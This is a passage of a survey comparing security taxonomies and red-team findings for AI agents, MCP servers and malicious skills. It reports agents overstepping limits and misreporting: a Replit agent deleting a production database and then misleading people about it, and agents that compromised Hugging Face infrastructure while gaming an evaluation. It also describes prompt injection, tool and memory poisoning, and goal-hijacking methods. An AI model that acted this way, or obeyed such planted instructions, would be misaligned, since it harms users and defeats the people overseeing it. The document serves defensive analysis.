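Most large studies of MCP servers have examined registry entries or source code without contacting a running server. Padilla, an independent security researcher, confirmed 640 live servers on the public internet and sent test requests to 414 of them in July 2026. Of those 414, 91.8% did not use OAuth. The tests found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an ordinary input. The 640 servers also had 687 tools that could run operating-system commands without access controls.

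The 91.8% figure can overstate the danger, because a missing login matters a great deal on a server that reads private files but very little on one that reports the weather, and some servers may use another kind of login. The 68 vulnerabilities are better evidence of danger, but one server can have several, so the count doesn't show what share of servers are unsafe. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round were gone three days later, and takes this as a sign that developers deploy quickly without a security review. Some of these servers may have been demonstrations with no real users. The study also leaves out servers that run on a user's own computer, which outsiders can't reach over the internet.

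Scans of source code can exaggerate risk by flagging vulnerabilities that aren't exploitable. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser analysed more than 19,000 repositories of MCP server code for Trend Micro and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities their AI tools identified were exploitable. Trend Micro sells security products, so it has little reason to understate this figure, which makes it more believable.

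Even counts of confirmed vulnerabilities depend on what is included. Microsoft says that 99 CVEs (numbered public records of known software flaws) appeared for MCP-related software in 2025. It doesn't name a source, but the number probably comes from an analysis of 99 MCP-related CVEs from that year, which *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis* credits to Arve Kjoelen, a former head of information security at McAfee.

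Other researchers started with similar numbers and discarded most of the records. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reduces 119 CVE records to 24 validated MCP vulnerabilities, partly because "MCP" also abbreviates other terms. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), two researchers reviewed 116 CVE entries and found 35 that directly concerned open-source MCP servers. They also searched security advisories and issue reports on GitHub, for a total of 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Kjoelen's figure of 99 may still be right, since it may cover a wider range of software. But it would be a poor basis for comparing MCP with another technology unless somebody counted both in the same way.

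The CVEs also provide little information about tool poisoning, which Microsoft mentions in the same sentence. About 60% of those Kjoelen analysed involved command injection, where a program runs text that it should have treated as data. This flaw was familiar long before AI assistants. A poisoned tool description can exist in a program with no coding errors, so there may be nothing to record as a CVE.

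### Malicious skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an assistant can load to perform a particular task. Unlike a remote MCP server, it runs on the user's own computer with the user's privileges. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026 and looked for malicious ones in several stages:

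- They searched the scripts and instructions for suspicious patterns, using a language model to help with the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
- They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment that contained fake keys, and watched whether it sent the keys elsewhere or did anything else suspicious. There were 762 that did.
- Two researchers independently reviewed these and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the original collection.

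Liu and colleagues found a malicious skill called math-calculator, whose script gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. Dehghantanha had earlier used a malicious calculator plug-in as a hypothetical example.

The researchers describe 157 as a lower bound, and their own checks suggest that the true number could be considerably higher. They reviewed a sample of 413 candidates that had not met their criteria and found that 1.9%, or about eight, were attacks they had missed. If the remaining candidates were similar, there would be about 80 missed attacks in all, which would raise the total by half. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code waiting for conditions that didn't occur during the 60-second test, so the test couldn't show what that code would do. They also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

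Looser definitions give much larger figures. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports high-severity findings in 5.2% of 31,132 skills from December 2025. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier scan that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, but note that it could not separate malice from developers' mistakes. Careless code may matter as much as malicious code to a user deciding whether to install a skill, but a taxonomy needs separate entries for the two because removing malicious publishers won't fix honest developers' mistakes.

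The best-known counts of malicious plug-ins concern ClawHub, a marketplace for the self-hosted assistant OpenClaw. Microsoft puts the number there at 336, again without naming a source, and the origin of that figure remains uncertain. The nearest match is an audit by the company Koi Security, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in February. Koi found 341 malicious plug-ins among 2,857, and 335 of them used a fake prerequisite to install the same password-stealing program. Microsoft's description of credential stealers posing as trading bots also resembles a report by the researcher Paul McCarty, but he found 386 malicious plug-ins, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*.

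Other audits of ClawHub reached quite different totals. *ClawdPwned* used a risk list from the security group OWASP to assess 2,556 skills, a sample almost as large as Koi's, and identified only 49 as likely malicious. *Technical Report* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills that its researchers confirmed by hand. They counted copies of the same skill under different authors separately, which raises the number, but didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged, which lowers it. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a later Cisco figure of over 800, or roughly a fifth of the registry.

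Much of this variation probably reflects when each audit took place and how active a few attackers were. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed in the other two registries. Removals also affect the counts. *Agent Skills in the Wild* excluded 7,353 skills because their repositories no longer existed, and warns that malicious skills may be over-represented among them. A marketplace that removes malicious skills quickly would therefore look safer in a snapshot, even if it received just as many.

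The contents of the skills are more informative for a taxonomy than the totals. Liu and colleagues found that 84.2% of the individual vulnerabilities were in the file of written instructions rather than in scripts, which seems to suggest a new kind of attack. *MalSkillBench* (2026), however, treats most of its sample of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub as ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting. In 86.3% of those skills, the user or the assistant first had to install a fake prerequisite. The findings are compatible, because a sentence in an instruction file can lead to the installation of conventional malware.

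A smaller group of skills targets the assistant itself. Liu and colleagues identified 16 that tried to override its instructions without downloading outside code, and 110 that downloaded and ran outside code without overriding instructions. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) groups 82 hidden malicious skills by the attacker's goal. Stealing credentials and installing malware are the most common goals, but some skills intercept every message the user sends or connect the assistant to an attacker's control server. A taxonomy that ranked risks by these counts would put attacks specific to assistants near the bottom, although that could change as attackers gain experience.

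### From defective tools to harmed users

None of these studies measures how often people suffer harm. Even if a fifth of the skills in a marketplace are malicious, few people may have been hurt if hardly anyone installed them, while one bad update to a popular connector could affect thousands. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how many people installed each tool, how often their assistants used it and whether attacks succeeded.

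Liu and colleagues cite research finding that 74.8% of malicious packages in PyPI, the main public registry for Python code, reached end users. This suggests that malicious skills on ClawHub may well have reached users too. But the figure doesn't show how many people each package reached, and skills may spread differently from Python libraries.

The studies also barely cover accidents. Liu and colleagues deliberately excluded vulnerabilities caused by negligence, and Padilla looked for weaknesses that an outside attacker could exploit. An expenses tool with a secure "delete" function would pass either test, even if assistants regularly misjudged when users wanted it called.

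### Who checks a tool

In 2023, OpenAI reviewed plug-ins before listing them and said it would remove any that changed. It required encrypted connections, and a confirmation step for requests that might change a user's data. Developers ran the plug-ins and controlled what happened to the data they received. Users chose what to install, managed their accounts with each service and decided whether to act on its recommendations.

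Iqbal and colleagues found signs that OpenAI's review of plug-ins was weak. Citing a public post, they report that a single person reviewed all the plug-ins. OpenAI prohibited developers from charging for plug-ins at the time, but PlaylistAI asked users for money. OpenAI also banned plug-ins from giving ChatGPT instructions in their responses, but a plug-in called AI Agents did so. At least one developer had reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

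The newer systems had even less review. The MCP standard treats OAuth as optional, according to Padilla, and common hosting services let a developer put a server on the public internet without any login. The two skill registries that Liu and colleagues studied did no vetting. As of January 2026, no vendor of AI agents ran an official registry that covered all the skills in use. The two registries removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them, but anyone could have installed one before then.

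This leaves much of the checking to users, who have little information to judge by. Liu and colleagues found that neither a skill's name nor the length of its instructions gave a useful warning. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can act through accounts the assistant is already logged in to, which makes the decision to install one important.

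Platforms could limit what a bad tool can do instead of trying to recognise every bad tool in advance. Iqbal and colleagues propose permissions like those on mobile phones and a separate environment for each plug-in. Separate environments would have limited AMZPRO's instruction to reply in English to the times when the user called AMZPRO. But people often connect several tools so that the assistant can combine them, for example to copy a date from a calendar into an expense claim. A platform that isolates tools therefore also needs rules about what information may pass between them.

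## Security practitioners' lists: OWASP and MITRE

Many security teams use short ranked lists to decide what to fix first. The best known come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. It has published top-ten lists of security problems since 2003, according to Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10*. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems.

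### How OWASP chooses ten risks

OWASP's contributors propose risks and review one another's drafts. Gaurav M and Goodman's *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, for example, is a draft entry on tool misuse with the reviewers' comments attached. Its first example was an email summariser that could also delete and send messages. A reviewer asked whether this was just a permissions problem. The reply was that it was, but that the example was still worth including because much depends on how an agent combines its tools.

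That draft became part of the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP released in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, report hundreds of contributors, thousands of comments and a review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and elsewhere. They cite an incident or a demonstrated attack for most entries. Several of the people they name work for companies that sell security products, so they see attacks that academics may miss but also have a commercial reason to take those attacks seriously.

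A community vote largely determines the ranking in the older Top 10 for LLM Applications. The 2026 edition, published in August, was the first to compare the vote with a large collection of incidents. Prompt injection stayed in first place despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Practitioners may overrate it, or the records may undercount it, because a victim who reports stolen files may never learn that a hidden instruction caused the theft.

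Accounts differ on where the vote and the data agree most. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which they fully agree. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says they agree most clearly on excessive agency. The two accounts may be using different measures of agreement. A risk's place on the list reflects expert judgement as well as evidence, so the third-ranked risk isn't necessarily the third most common.

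### From plug-in design to excessive agency

The first Top 10 for LLM Applications, in 2023, had two entries about tools. According to the summary in *OWASP Top 10 Risks to Secure LLM Applications*, "Insecure Plugin Design" covered plug-ins that accepted untrusted input and had poor access controls, which could let an attacker run code. "Excessive Agency" covered systems that gave the model too much freedom to act.

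The 2025 edition moved Excessive Agency from eighth place to sixth and dropped the entry for plug-in design. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* still covers some of the old entry's subject matter, such as a plug-in that should run one specific system command but fails to block others. It refers to "extensions" because vendors call them tools, skills or plug-ins. This change in vocabulary probably explains part of the removal, and a missing input check is also an ordinary software flaw, for which OWASP already had separate guidance. Still, the new arrangement mainly addresses developers who connect tools. A company that builds an expenses plug-in has to find the advice meant for it across several entries.

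OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model malfunction. It has three root causes, which could all occur in the expenses plug-in:

- **Excessive functionality.** The worker only wants to file claims, but the plug-in also lets the assistant delete them and change bank details. The developer could choose a plug-in without these functions.
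- **Excessive permissions.** The plug-in connects through an account that can open every employee's claims, although it is acting for one person. A token restricted to her own claims would protect her colleagues.
- **Excessive autonomy.** The assistant can delete a claim without asking anyone. The expenses service could hold each deletion until the worker approves it.

These remedies protect against different mistakes. If the worker sometimes needs to delete claims, the developer can't remove that function, and a token limited to her own claims would still let the assistant delete the wrong one. Only the approval step could prevent that, and only if she reads what she is approving. OWASP also recommends that the outside service check each request against its own rules, because the model shouldn't decide what it is allowed to do. OWASP treats logs and rate limits as ways to reduce damage,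 since they don't prevent the first bad action.

In the 2026 edition, Excessive Agency rose again, to third, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The list still has no separate entry for plug-in design.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

The agentic list splits Excessive Agency into separate risks and adds risks from memory and from communication between agents. The descriptions below draw on the slides in Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, and on the short definitions in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025).

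| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent reuses, leaks or inherits access it shouldn't have |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, plug-in, prompt or outside agent changes behaviour or exposes data |
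| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in memory or stored documents affects later tasks |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One agent's error spreads through others |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust an agent too much and approve something harmful |
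| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose while seeming legitimate |

**Tool misuse (ASI02)** can occur without anyone exceeding their permissions. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an MCP tool accepts plain-language commands, such as a request to clean up old items and summarise the result. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and emails the summary and the affected data to an outsider. Because the agent was allowed to use both tools, a credential check would not detect the misuse.

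**Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03)** concerns how the agent got its authority. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant with a powerful token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects. During a handover, the token leaks to another agent with fewer privileges. An attacker then asks that agent to make a private project public, and the token lets it do so.

Sotiropoulos calls the second agent a confused deputy, but the draft on tool misuse used the same term for one agent that persuades another to do something. A comment on the draft suggested treating the problem as one of identity if agent A pretends to be someone else, and as tool misuse if A simply persuades agent B to do something B was already authorised to do. Where both happen, the comment treats identity as the primary cause if the impersonation made the misuse possible. The rule is useful, but applying it requires logs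 that show which identity each agent used.

**Supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04)** involve components that an agent loads while it is running, often without strong checks, whereas NIST's value-chain category mainly concerns components that developers choose in advance. The draft by Gaurav M and Goodman places unsafe use of a trusted tool under ASI02, and a tool that is itself poisoned, malicious or an impostor under ASI04. If an honest provider rewrites a tool's description badly, the problem doesn't clearly fit either entry.

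**Human trust (ASI09)** includes cases where a person makes the final decision. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. The assistant then tells a finance worker that a supplier payment has passed the policy checks, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, investigators can miss the agent's part in such an event because the audited action belongs to the human. Human approval, the usual remedy for excessive autonomy, therefore only helps if the person can judge the request by something other than the agent's own explanation.

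### The list for MCP

OWASP also has an MCP Top 10, which is still in beta. The first five entries on OWASP's project page are poorly managed tokens and exposed secrets, permissions that gradually widen, tool poisoning, software supply-chain attacks and command injection. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / MCP Top 10* summarises the other five as subversion of intent, authentication failures, gaps in audit records, shadow deployments and over-sharing of context.

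These categories fit the plug-in more closely than those of the agentic list. Tool poisoning has its own entry, whereas ASI04 groups it with compromised models and outside agents. The category for over-sharing context could cover the unnecessary note about Dana's sick leave that the assistant sent to the expenses company, even though there was no attack. But the list applies to only one protocol, and an expenses plug-in that connects in another way could leak the same note.

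### Attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS

OWASP's categories describe types of weakness or failure, while ATLAS lists attackers' techniques and groups them by the goals they serve. ATLAS also has case studies that break real attacks and researchers' demonstrations into steps.

OWASP's agentic list puts an email that makes an assistant forward private messages under goal hijack. An analyst using ATLAS would record indirect prompt injection as one step and the theft of data through the assistant's mail tool as another. ATLAS has added techniques for attacks on agents, including poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and taking data out through its tools. Recording each step separately helps a team detect an attack partway through, because each step may leave different traces.

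The two approaches can be used together. The 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications includes mappings to ATLAS, and Aviatrix's *Living off the Agent* maps the tool misuse entry (ASI02) to it. But the match can't be complete, since ASI02 includes failures that begin with an ambiguous prompt. ATLAS covers only events with an attacker, so it leaves out these failures however serious they are.

### The five cases under the agentic list

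| Case | Closest entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful request | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Poor: the assistant does what its dishonest user wants |
| 2. Misread request | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Fairly precise: ambiguous prompts are among the causes |
| 3. Planted instruction | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Precise |
| 4. Changed description | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Precise for a malicious change, though not for its timing |
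| 5. Combined disclosure | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Poor: every tool works as intended |

The results are almost the reverse of those for AIR 2024, which had a precise category for the fraudulent claims but none for the cause of the leaked messages. OWASP's contributors mostly ask how someone could turn an agent against the organisation that runs it. A worker who uses a properly functioning assistant to lie to his employer is committing fraud, which a security team might reasonably leave to the finance department.

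The clinic disclosure fits the entry a little better if we also count the entry's safeguards. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* recommends watching for sequences of tool calls that look legitimate individually but together produce an unauthorised result. But the worker had asked for the report, and the manager was entitled to receive it. The "Sensitive Information Disclosure" entry in the list for LLM applications describes the harm more directly, since it covers personal and health data.

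### Accidents and outsiders

A common objection to security lists, supported by some evidence, is that they assume an attacker and so deal poorly with honest mistakes. In its press release for the agentic list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) presents tool misuse as one way attackers can subvert an agent. Sotiropoulos's explanation of tool misuse also concerns attackers who influence the choice of tools. A reviewer noticed that the draft lacked an example they considered classic, in which an agent picks up wrong information that nobody planted and enters a false income figure in the company's accounts.

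However, several entries do cover accidents. Excessive Agency is the clearest example because its definition applies whatever caused the malfunction, and its listed triggers include a poorly performing model. Akto's summary of ASI02 includes the agent's own incorrect reasoning, and Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* includes flawed planning. Sotiropoulos illustrates cascading failures with a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents then shut down services. Either an attacker or the model's own error could cause the false alarm. The tool misuse entry in the list of agent risks that OWASP published with its AIVSS scoring system also covers an agent that misinterprets a tool's output.

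These accidents fall under different entries, though. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* applies the tool misuse entry to an incident in which a developer asked Google's coding assistant to clear a project cache and it deleted an entire drive. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put another accidental deletion under rogue agents. In that case, an agent on the coding platform Replit invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. The misleading answers may justify the separate entry, but anyone counting accidental deletions would have to search both entries, where they are mixed with attacks.

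This may not matter much for prevention, since tighter permissions limit both attacks and accidents. It matters more for testing, because testers who start from a list of attacks tend to write attacks. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) took inspiration from OWASP's work on agents for a seven-domain taxonomy that goes beyond security to include reliability and the quality of an agent's output. But they generated 120 adversarial scenarios for each domain and discarded conversations in which no attack clearly progressed. The tests would therefore not include an ordinary user who asks an assistant to "tidy up" her expenses, even under reliability.

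Harm to outsiders is harder to fit into OWASP's list than accidental harm. OWASP describes the effects of excessive agency as effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are properties of data and systems. Some of its examples do include harm to other people. In a copy of the 2023 text, *LLM08*, a malicious email makes the assistant send spam to strangers from the user's mailbox. In the 2025 version, the assistant forwards sensitive messages to the attacker, so the main victim is the mailbox's owner. OWASP proposes the same three remedies for both versions.

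Those remedies would do little for Dana, because the assistant needed the calendar and expense records for the report. The worker could have prevented the disclosure by reviewing the draft, but only if she had noticed that it revealed someone else's illness. A security team checking for unauthorised access would find none, because the access rules protect the company's data and don't record what Dana would have wanted her client's manager to know.

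## Company taxonomies revised after red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find out how it fails. Unlike an expert vote, it shows whether an attack on a working product succeeds. Microsoft is the best case for judging what this evidence adds to a taxonomy. Its AI Red Team published a list of failure modes for agents in April 2025, spent a year attacking deployed agents, and published a revised list in June 2026.

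### Microsoft's first version

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes 27 failure modes. The team interviewed outside developers building agents and consulted groups across Microsoft. They also tested existing systems, reviewed their code and threat models (accounts of who might attack a system and how), and talked to researchers about designs still in development.

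Microsoft's accounts differ on how much of the list came from testing. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* puts the red teaming of Microsoft's own agents first and describes the interviews as a way to refine the result. A year later, Microsoft called the same list "largely forward-looking". Microsoft's red team did have relevant experience by then. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, it had carried out 80 operations since 2021, with plug-ins accounting for 16% of this work and copilots for 15%.

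The taxonomy has two axes. A security failure costs the system its confidentiality, integrity or availability, while a safety failure typically harms users or society. A failure is "novel" if it is unique to agents, and "existing" if other AI systems also show it but agents make it likelier or more damaging. The 27 entries fall into four groups:

- Six novel security failures, in which an attacker compromises an agent, adds a malicious one, impersonates one, tampers with the way a system creates new ones, redirects the flow of work, or spreads a jailbreak (input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) over several agents.
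- Four novel safety failures, which are harmful content in messages between agents, unequal treatment of users who compete for an agent's help, an organisation's loss of knowledge, and agents that put their objective ahead of people's safety.
- Ten existing security failures, including indirect prompt injection, poisoned memory, compromised tools, incorrect permissions and excessive agency.
- Seven existing safety failures, including hallucination, misinterpretation of instructions, and requests for consent that don't tell the user enough.

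Bryan and colleagues expect all six of the security failures they class as "novel" in systems with several agents. An office assistant that works alone with an expenses plug-in would therefore face mainly failures they class as "existing", including a compromised tool.

The list handles accidents better than most security lists do. In the example for "misinterpretation of instructions", a user discussing one record in a database tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. This is almost identical to the misread request among the five test cases. Other accidents appear under different categories. Under excessive agency, which is classed as a security failure, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee and the agent dismisses the employee through the HR system. Under the novel safety failures, an agent that must keep adding entries to a full database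 deletes old ones to make room. None of these examples involves an attacker, so an analyst can't tell from the label "security" whether there was one.

Bryan and colleagues also report a small experiment on poisoned memory. They built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and sent it one message containing an instruction to forward correspondence about the company's code to an outsider. The assistant stored the instruction and obeyed it for four of ten later emails on that subject. In the other six cases it hadn't checked its memory. When the researchers changed the system instructions to encourage such checks, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. The mail tool worked correctly throughout. Ten emails and one model are too few for a reliable rate, but the increase matters because a developer might well add the same instruction to make an assistant more thorough.

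### Seven additions in 2026

Microsoft gives four reasons for revising the list: a year of red-team results and three changes in the market. First, open-source agents spread faster than security teams had prepared for. OpenClaw users created more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours of its release in January 2026, and an audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities. Second, MCP became the usual way to connect tools, and its recorded flaws accumulated. Third, agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would, moved from research into products.

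Four of the seven new failure modes matter more for an assistant with plug-ins than the other three, which have little to do with tools. In inter-agent trust escalation, a compromised agent claims a role or permissions it doesn't have, and the agent coordinating the work accepts the claim. Visual attacks exploit agents that read screens, using content that looks harmless to a person but contains instructions. In session context contamination, an attacker introduces information early in a long session that biases the agent's later steps.

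Agentic supply chain compromise covers tampering with the outside components an agent relies on, such as plug-in registries, MCP servers and prompt templates. Microsoft calls this failure novel because it became possible only when agents began reading tool definitions in ordinary language from other companies' registries. The 2025 version classed compromised tools as an existing failure, but its example was an attacker who edited a plug-in's code so that it sent documents to the wrong address, whereas an attacker can poison a tool's description without changing any code. The two entries still overlap, since the older definition also included an attacker who uses a tool's response to give the agent new instructions.

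MCP and plug-in abuse covers poisoned tool descriptions, instructions from the server, one server overriding another, and other misuse of the trust the protocol assumes. The expenses plug-in whose description changes after approval fits both this entry and the supply-chain entry. An analyst could use the supply-chain entry for how the bad component got into the system and the MCP entry for what it did there, but the announcement doesn't give this rule. OWASP's agentic list avoids the overlap by putting both under ASI04.

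Microsoft added "goal hijacking" to cover instructions that seem to serve the task but redirect the agent's goal, without the attacker fully taking over the agent. Suppose a worker asks an assistant to find her the cheapest hotel, and a booking site's page contains an instruction to count the site's loyalty points as a discount. The assistant still searches for hotels, and each step looks like part of the task, but its goal is now to send her to that site. OWASP's "Agent Goal Hijack" is broader and would also include the planted instruction to forward private messages, which Microsoft lists as prompt injection. Matching the entries by name would therefore be misleading, as with "confused deputy".

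Capability disclosure means an agent reveals how it works, including the names of its tools, the inputs they accept and the conditions under which it asks for consent. Leaked chatbot instructions are mostly an embarrassment, but an attacker can use an agent's leaked instructions to learn which actions are available. In many of the red team's most damaging attacks, the testers first obtained such details, often just by asking. The disclosure may harm nobody by itself, so it wouldn't belong in a taxonomy of harms. Secrecy can't be the main defence, though, because an MCP server normally supplies its tools' names and input formats to the clients that connect to it.

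All seven additions describe something an attacker does or could exploit, and none deals with an assistant that misunderstands an honest request. One would expect this focus from a year of red teaming, so it doesn't show that accidents were rarer.

### Findings without counts

Microsoft describes its test results in phrases such as "high frequency" and "highly effective", without giving the number of tests or systems or the share of attacks that succeeded. The most consistent finding was that human approval often failed as a safeguard. Prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, and the testers often combined them. Contaminated sessions were hard to detect because no single step looked clearly abnormal.

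In *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk*, a press report from May 2025, Pete Bryan of the red team named four failures as the most immediate: agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, bypassed human approval and memory poisoning. The last three were among the main findings a year later, so the team's prediction was largely accurate, at least for its own tests. But the same team made the prediction, chose the attacks and described the results, and testers tend to look hardest for weaknesses they already expect.

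Microsoft also says that the year's findings "falsified" some of the first version's predictions. Readers can see what red teaming added to the taxonomy, but the announcement doesn't identify the failed predictions or mention any category that the team removed. Knowing which predictions failed would show where interviews and threat models had misled the team.

Some of the resulting recommendations would also help with accidents such as the deleted records. Microsoft advises developers to base approval requests on the actual tool call instead of the agent's description of it, and to require stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse. The 2025 version had already identified uninformative approval requests as a problem, giving the example of a user who approves an email without learning who will receive it or what it contains.

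### Where other companies draw the lines

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, revised its taxonomy in 2026, nine months after publishing the first version. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* introduces a heading called "Agentic Autonomy Failures" for agents that go wrong without an identifiable instruction from outside. It has three parts:

- Excessive agency, when an agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval.
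- Goal drift, when it substitutes a different goal or gradually abandons its constraints.
- Reward hacking, when it pursues the appearance of success, for example by gaming the measure that someone uses to check its work.

Cisco classifies the deletion of a production database on Replit's platform under its new heading, excessive agency, while OWASP's contributors put the incident under rogue agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Cisco classifies this as both reward hacking and excessive agency, because the agents were trying to influence their scores and went beyond the limits of the test.

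The new heading separates failures by where the agent's direction came from, which isn't quite the same as whether anyone attacked it. If a tool's response introduces a new goal, Cisco classifies the result as goal hijacking. An honest plug-in provider's badly written output would therefore be grouped with attacks if it sent the assistant off course. The assistant that misread a request and deleted records instead of archiving them is also hard to classify. It had permission to delete, was still trying to do what the user wanted, and wasn't faking success, so none of the three parts clearly fits.

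Cisco has gone further than most in writing rules for hard cases. Its specifications for the three new categories require judging the whole course of a task and distinguishing a brief deviation that the agent corrects itself from one that continues. A user stopping the agent doesn't count as self-correction. A complete rollback can remove the label for a bad outcome but not the record of an authorisation violation. Such rules would make incident counts more consistent, although measuring by how much would require a test with independent coders.

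NVIDIA's framework, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), treats safety as the overall aim of preventing unacceptable outcomes, whether from attacks or honest errors, and security as one part of it. It distinguishes emergent risks, which come from combinations such as a chain of tool calls, from residual risks, which remain after developers have tested the model alone. It also traces how a fault in one component can become a system-level harm. For example, untrusted data from a tool may look like a minor technical flaw until the agent uses it to make a payment.

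Their definition includes accidents. In one example, a user asks an agent to plan her day efficiently, and it cancels a doctor's appointment to make her more productive. But the evidence behind the definition is narrower, because the tests mostly concern attacks. The researchers published 10,796 recorded runs of NVIDIA's own research assistant, and only 400 (under 4%) were benign.

Google starts with a map of an agent's parts: the application that receives input, the reasoning core, the orchestration layer that manages memory and tools, and the display of the answer. Third-party tools belong to the orchestration layer, where Google names deceptive tool descriptions as a key risk. The map helps engineers decide where to put a control, but it is less useful for an event that involves several parts, such as the clinic disclosure. IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a public catalogue of AI risks, also has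 a category for agents.

| Taxonomy | Unit classified | Place of third-party tools | Failures without an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues, 2025 | Failure modes, by safety or security and by novelty | An existing security failure, "tool compromise" | Several entries, under both safety and security |
| Microsoft, 2026 additions | Failure modes, mostly patterns of attack | Two overlapping entries, for the supply chain and for MCP and plug-ins | No new entry |
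| Cisco, version 2 | Objectives, divided into techniques | A possible source of outside direction | A separate objective, though plain misunderstandings fit poorly |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Risks that pass from components to the whole system | One of the components where a hazard can begin | Part of safety |
| Google | Risks placed on a map of components | Part of orchestration | "Accidental rogue actions" |

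The lists also define some of the same terms differently. In Microsoft's 2025 version, "agent injection" means adding a malicious agent to a multi-agent system. Ghosh and colleagues use the term for cases where a plug-in retrieves a web page with hidden instructions, which Microsoft would call prompt injection.

### New risks or inherited access

Companies also disagree about whether agents need new categories. In the opinion article *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit.

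A good argument for this view is that an agent can do only what its credentials and tools allow. If an expenses assistant reveals everyone's salaries, somebody gave it access to them, and a careless employee or a stolen password could have exposed them too. The remedy in each case is to remove unnecessary access, as security teams have known for decades. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* describes Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which warns that agents accumulate access that organisations rarely revoke, even after the original task has ended. A new name for the resulting failure might distract a company from removing that access.

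Microsoft's results give this side some support. The three predicted failures that its testers later found so often were all classed as "existing" in the 2025 taxonomy. The Digital Defense Report also has figures from 90 days of activity on Microsoft's Azure AI services. According to Mondaq, malicious links passed on through model and tool outputs made up 52% of observed attack activity, attempts to get around safety rules 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. Malicious links are not new, even if they now arrive through an assistant's answer. However, these figures cover only attack activity on one company's services. They leave out accidents and don't show which attacks did the most damage.

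Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* that giving a language model tools and long tasks produces failures unlike those of traditional software or a language model on its own. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly argues that several agents that are each safe may not be safe together, because one agent's unreliable work can spread to the rest.

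The clinic disclosure is a strong example for this side, because every permission involved would have passed an access review. The changed tool description is another, since a permissions review wouldn't reveal a change in the text that guides how access is used when the access itself stays the same.

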